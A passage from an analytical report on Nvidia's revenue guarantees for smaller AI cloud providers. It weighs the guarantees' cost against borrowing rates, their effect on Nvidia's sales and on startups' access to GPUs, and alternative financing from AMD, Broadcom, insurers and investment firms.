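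Nvidia's own credit may also weaken. S&P, which rates Nvidia AA, has warned that it may lower the rating because of concerns about management and governance, Faisal reports. A one-step cut would still leave Nvidia with much stronger credit than any AI cloud, so it would probably make these loans only slightly more expensive.

Overall, data center lending in Asia Pacific was still growing. Borrowers there had raised $36.9 billion in 2026 by December 2, 45% more than in 2025, according to AsiaOne. The difficulty seems to mainly affect young clouds and projects that might not get a license.

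### What a cloud pays for the guarantee

A participating cloud gives Nvidia part of its income from renting out GPUs, and Nvidia has reportedly asked some clouds to let it approve their customers. Nvidia's share falls over the life of the contract, according to The State of AI's *Nvidia to Take a Cut of Some Customers' Sales*, which relays reporting by The Information. A falling share would help the cloud keep a larger portion of its income as the chips age and rents decline.

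Whether Nvidia's guarantee is worth its price depends on how the cloud could borrow without it. The invented cloud with 10,000 GPUs, which borrows $350 million over five years, would pay about $85 million a year at 7% and about $95 million at 11%, the higher of the two recent rates on loans that CoreWeave guaranteed. By lowering the rate from 11% to 7%, Nvidia's guarantee would save the cloud about $9 million a year, but the cloud would give Nvidia $25.4 million in a good year.

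On those terms, a cloud that can borrow at 11% would do better without the program, unless it highly values protection against a slump. The savings on loan payments would cover the cost of the guarantee only if the cloud would otherwise have to borrow at about 17.5%, a higher rate than any in the table. Nvidia's real share may be smaller than the invented 20%, which would lower the break-even rate.

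This suggests that the program will mainly attract clouds that lenders would otherwise turn down or charge very high rates. That fits its stated purpose, since a guarantee for CoreWeave would do little to widen access. But it also means that Nvidia will tend to guarantee the riskiest clouds, much as an insurer that charges everyone the same price attracts customers who expect to make claims. Nvidia can charge riskier clouds more or turn them away, but then fewer of the clouds that most need help will get it.

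### Nvidia's sales beyond the hyperscalers

If the program is shifting many GPUs to smaller buyers, the change should eventually appear in Nvidia's sales. Nvidia divides its data center revenue between hyperscalers and a second group made up of AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses. The table shows both in billions of dollars. The 2025 figures are calculated from growth rates reported in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026).

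| Quarter ending in | AI clouds, industrial and enterprise | Hyperscalers | Share of the first group |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | About 16.1 | About 35.1 | 31% |
| July 2026 | 40.3 | 48.7 | 45% |
| October 2026 | 47.5 | 60.1 | 44% |

The first group's share rose by 14 percentage points between October 2025 and July 2026. The program can't have caused much of the increase, because Nvidia introduced it less than four weeks before the July quarter ended. The share fell slightly in the program's first full quarter.

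That small drop doesn't show that the program failed, either. It amounts to about $1.2 billion of sales, and the timing of a few large shipments could explain it. Sales to the group still grew by 18% in three months, but sales to hyperscalers grew faster.

The group is also far too broad for its sales to show the program's effect. It includes factories, established AI clouds such as CoreWeave and, according to Tunguz, the leading AI labs. Some of its GPUs end up serving hyperscalers. The program's sales are small by comparison. Firmus's reported order of server racks may be worth $15 billion, and hardware for Sharon AI and Zankore might add $4.3 billion at Kress's figure of $25 billion per gigawatt. Over two years, the total would average about $2.4 billion a quarter, or 5% of the group's October sales. Some of those chips would have gone to other members of the group anyway.

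Nvidia could still revise the October split between customer groups, although nothing suggests that it is wrong. On December 4, the company told regulators that it could not file its full quarterly report on time and disclosed a serious weakness in its financial controls, according to Yam News. Nvidia was reexamining some shipments of restricted products from Taiwan.

Tunguz reads the lower share as a warning, because AI clouds need Nvidia's financial strength to grow. In this view, Kress's November promise to be selective means clouds must bring their own capital and powered buildings. If fewer clouds can then afford GPUs, Nvidia will depend more on hyperscalers, which are trying to replace its chips.

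The logic is sound, but one quarter's figures are weak evidence for it. Nvidia probably agreed to sell most of the chips it shipped in October well before it tightened its terms. Any effect should appear in 2027, when the clouds Nvidia turned away would have received their chips. A tighter policy could also help Nvidia keep its smaller customers. If it guaranteed too many weak clouds and several failed, lenders might avoid the rest, and Nvidia would lose far more sales than by refusing a few deals now.

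### What startups have gained so far

No startup is publicly known to be renting GPUs under the program. Nvidia's July announcement named Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI as examples of demand, not as participants. It quoted executives of Sharon AI and Firmus but nobody from the three startups, and none of the three seems to have commented on the program since. They may well want the capacity, but only Nvidia has said the program would help them.

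The customers that participating clouds have described are mostly larger companies. Zankore's founders said in August that it had secured "blue-chip customers" for about 200 megawatts, Fortune reported. Faisal describes its clients as mainly American financial technology companies. Zankore's announcement, however, promised computing power to startups and developers in Southeast Asia. Sharon AI's prospective customers also wanted longer contracts than most startups will accept.

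It is also unclear why Zankore needed Nvidia's help when it already had early customers. If it had firm contracts for 200 megawatts, it should have been able to borrow for the first 100. The commitments may have been less firm than they sounded, or lenders may not have trusted the customers to pay for long enough, which is the problem Nvidia says it is solving.

#### Rents and waiting times

Startups were paying more for GPUs in the fall of 2026 than when the program began. The increase can't be attributed to the program, because few if any of its GPUs were running. Participating clouds have not published how long customers wait for capacity or what contract lengths they offer startups, so the program's effect on either is unknown.

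Nvidia said in July that startups could get computing power faster, without waiting for a site, electricity and construction. That is true for the very few startups that would otherwise build their own data centers. For those that rent, someone still has to complete those steps first. The Next Web described Nvidia's pitch as selling "capacity that already exists," but Zankore had not built its first 100 megawatts by September, and most of Sharon AI's capacity was not yet earning revenue that fall.

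Once the GPUs are running, the guarantee could limit how far rents fall in a slump. If Nvidia pays Sharon AI $2.33 an hour for a GPU that nobody rents, Sharon AI has no reason to rent it to a startup for $1.80, though an unprotected cloud with debts to pay would accept that price. Startups would then miss out on bargains like those they found when H100 rents fell in 2024. Nvidia could avoid the problem by letting clouds rent below the guaranteed price and paying the difference, but no such term is public.

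GPU rents may already be falling. Faisal reports that in early December, AI developers were reselling rented GPU capacity they did not need, and that prices on some long-term leases had fallen sharply. Faisal gives no figures or sources, so this is weak evidence. If the report is right, some startups may find cheaper GPUs through other developers before the program's sites open.

### Whether the guarantees add GPUs or redirect them

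When Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, helping one cloud buy GPUs mostly means another customer waits. Based on Kress's forecasts, this will likely remain true through the next fiscal year, because customers want more chips than Nvidia expects to supply.

Redirected chips can still help startups, depending on who would have bought them. Suppose 10,000 GPUs go to a participating cloud instead of a hyperscaler. Hyperscalers rent to startups too, so assume this one would have rented 3,000 of the GPUs to startups. If the cloud rents 8,000 to startups, they gain access to 5,000 more. If it rents the whole cluster to one large AI lab, startups lose access to 3,000. The choice of tenants therefore matters as much to startups as the financing, which is the best argument for Nvidia's reported preference for several smaller tenants.

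The guarantees could add capacity in other circumstances. If Nvidia has ordered too many components, as The Wall Street Journal reported, clouds with guarantees could buy chips that Nvidia might not otherwise have made. A regional cloud may also have electricity that nobody else can use. If Amazon has chips in Virginia that it can't yet power, while Sharon AI has power available in Melbourne, sending the next GPUs to Melbourne would get more of them running sooner.

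In the near term, the program probably mainly changes who gets the chips. Over several years, a larger group of buyers could also lead Nvidia and its suppliers to expand production, but they were already expanding quickly to serve hyperscalers and the leading AI labs, and three clouds with about 530 megawatts between them would not change those plans much. The program would increase the total number of chips mainly if demand from the largest buyers weakened, which is also when Nvidia would be most likely to have to pay.

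### Other ways to finance GPUs

Nvidia's plan to raise more than $500 billion with six financial firms could eventually provide far more money than the program. In August 2026, Nvidia signed preliminary agreements with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR, under which the firms would finance only data centers built with Nvidia's hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia teams up with financial giants*. Nvidia describes the $500 billion as outside capital that the firms could raise over time, not as a single fund. The Wall Street Journal reported that no deals had closed by November.

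The program's first deal may have appeared in December, when SpaceX filed the terms of a lease for up to $51.3 billion of GPUs from a company that Apollo manages. According to Cape Fear Advisors, four of the six firms are part of the group behind the deal. The filings don't show whether the lease is part of Nvidia's program. SpaceX pays 15% of the cost up front, or about $7.7 billion if it takes all the GPUs. If this was the first deal, the money went to a company with an investment-grade rating that could have borrowed in other ways.

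Small clouds may have to wait longer. Nvidia says the plan is for "qualified" AI labs, businesses and AI clouds, and the firms will want some assurance of getting their clients' money back. A cloud without long customer contracts might need a revenue floor from the program to qualify for the plan, so the plan and the program may work better together than as alternatives.

Insurance would be a more direct substitute, although Nvidia's talks with insurers have not led to any public agreement. If insurers covered part of the lenders' losses, a cloud could pay a premium instead of sharing its revenue, and might keep more control over which customers it serves. But insurers would also lack data on what old GPUs are worth, and unlike Nvidia, they don't earn a profit on the chips that could offset losses if they misjudge that value. They might charge young clouds more than Nvidia does, or ask Nvidia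 to bear the first losses.

AMD's offer to rent back unused GPUs covers nearly the same risk as Nvidia's guarantee. A cloud with offers from both companies could bargain over the revenue share and the conditions. But it would have to buy AMD's chips to use AMD's offer, and many startups have built their software on Nvidia's CUDA.

Broadcom has also guaranteed financing for buyers of its chips, but it mostly makes custom AI chips for a few very large companies, so its guarantees are less likely to reach a cloud that rents to many small customers. AMD is probably the most realistic alternative to Nvidia for such a cloud, unless the cloud can persuade its customers to pay in advance.
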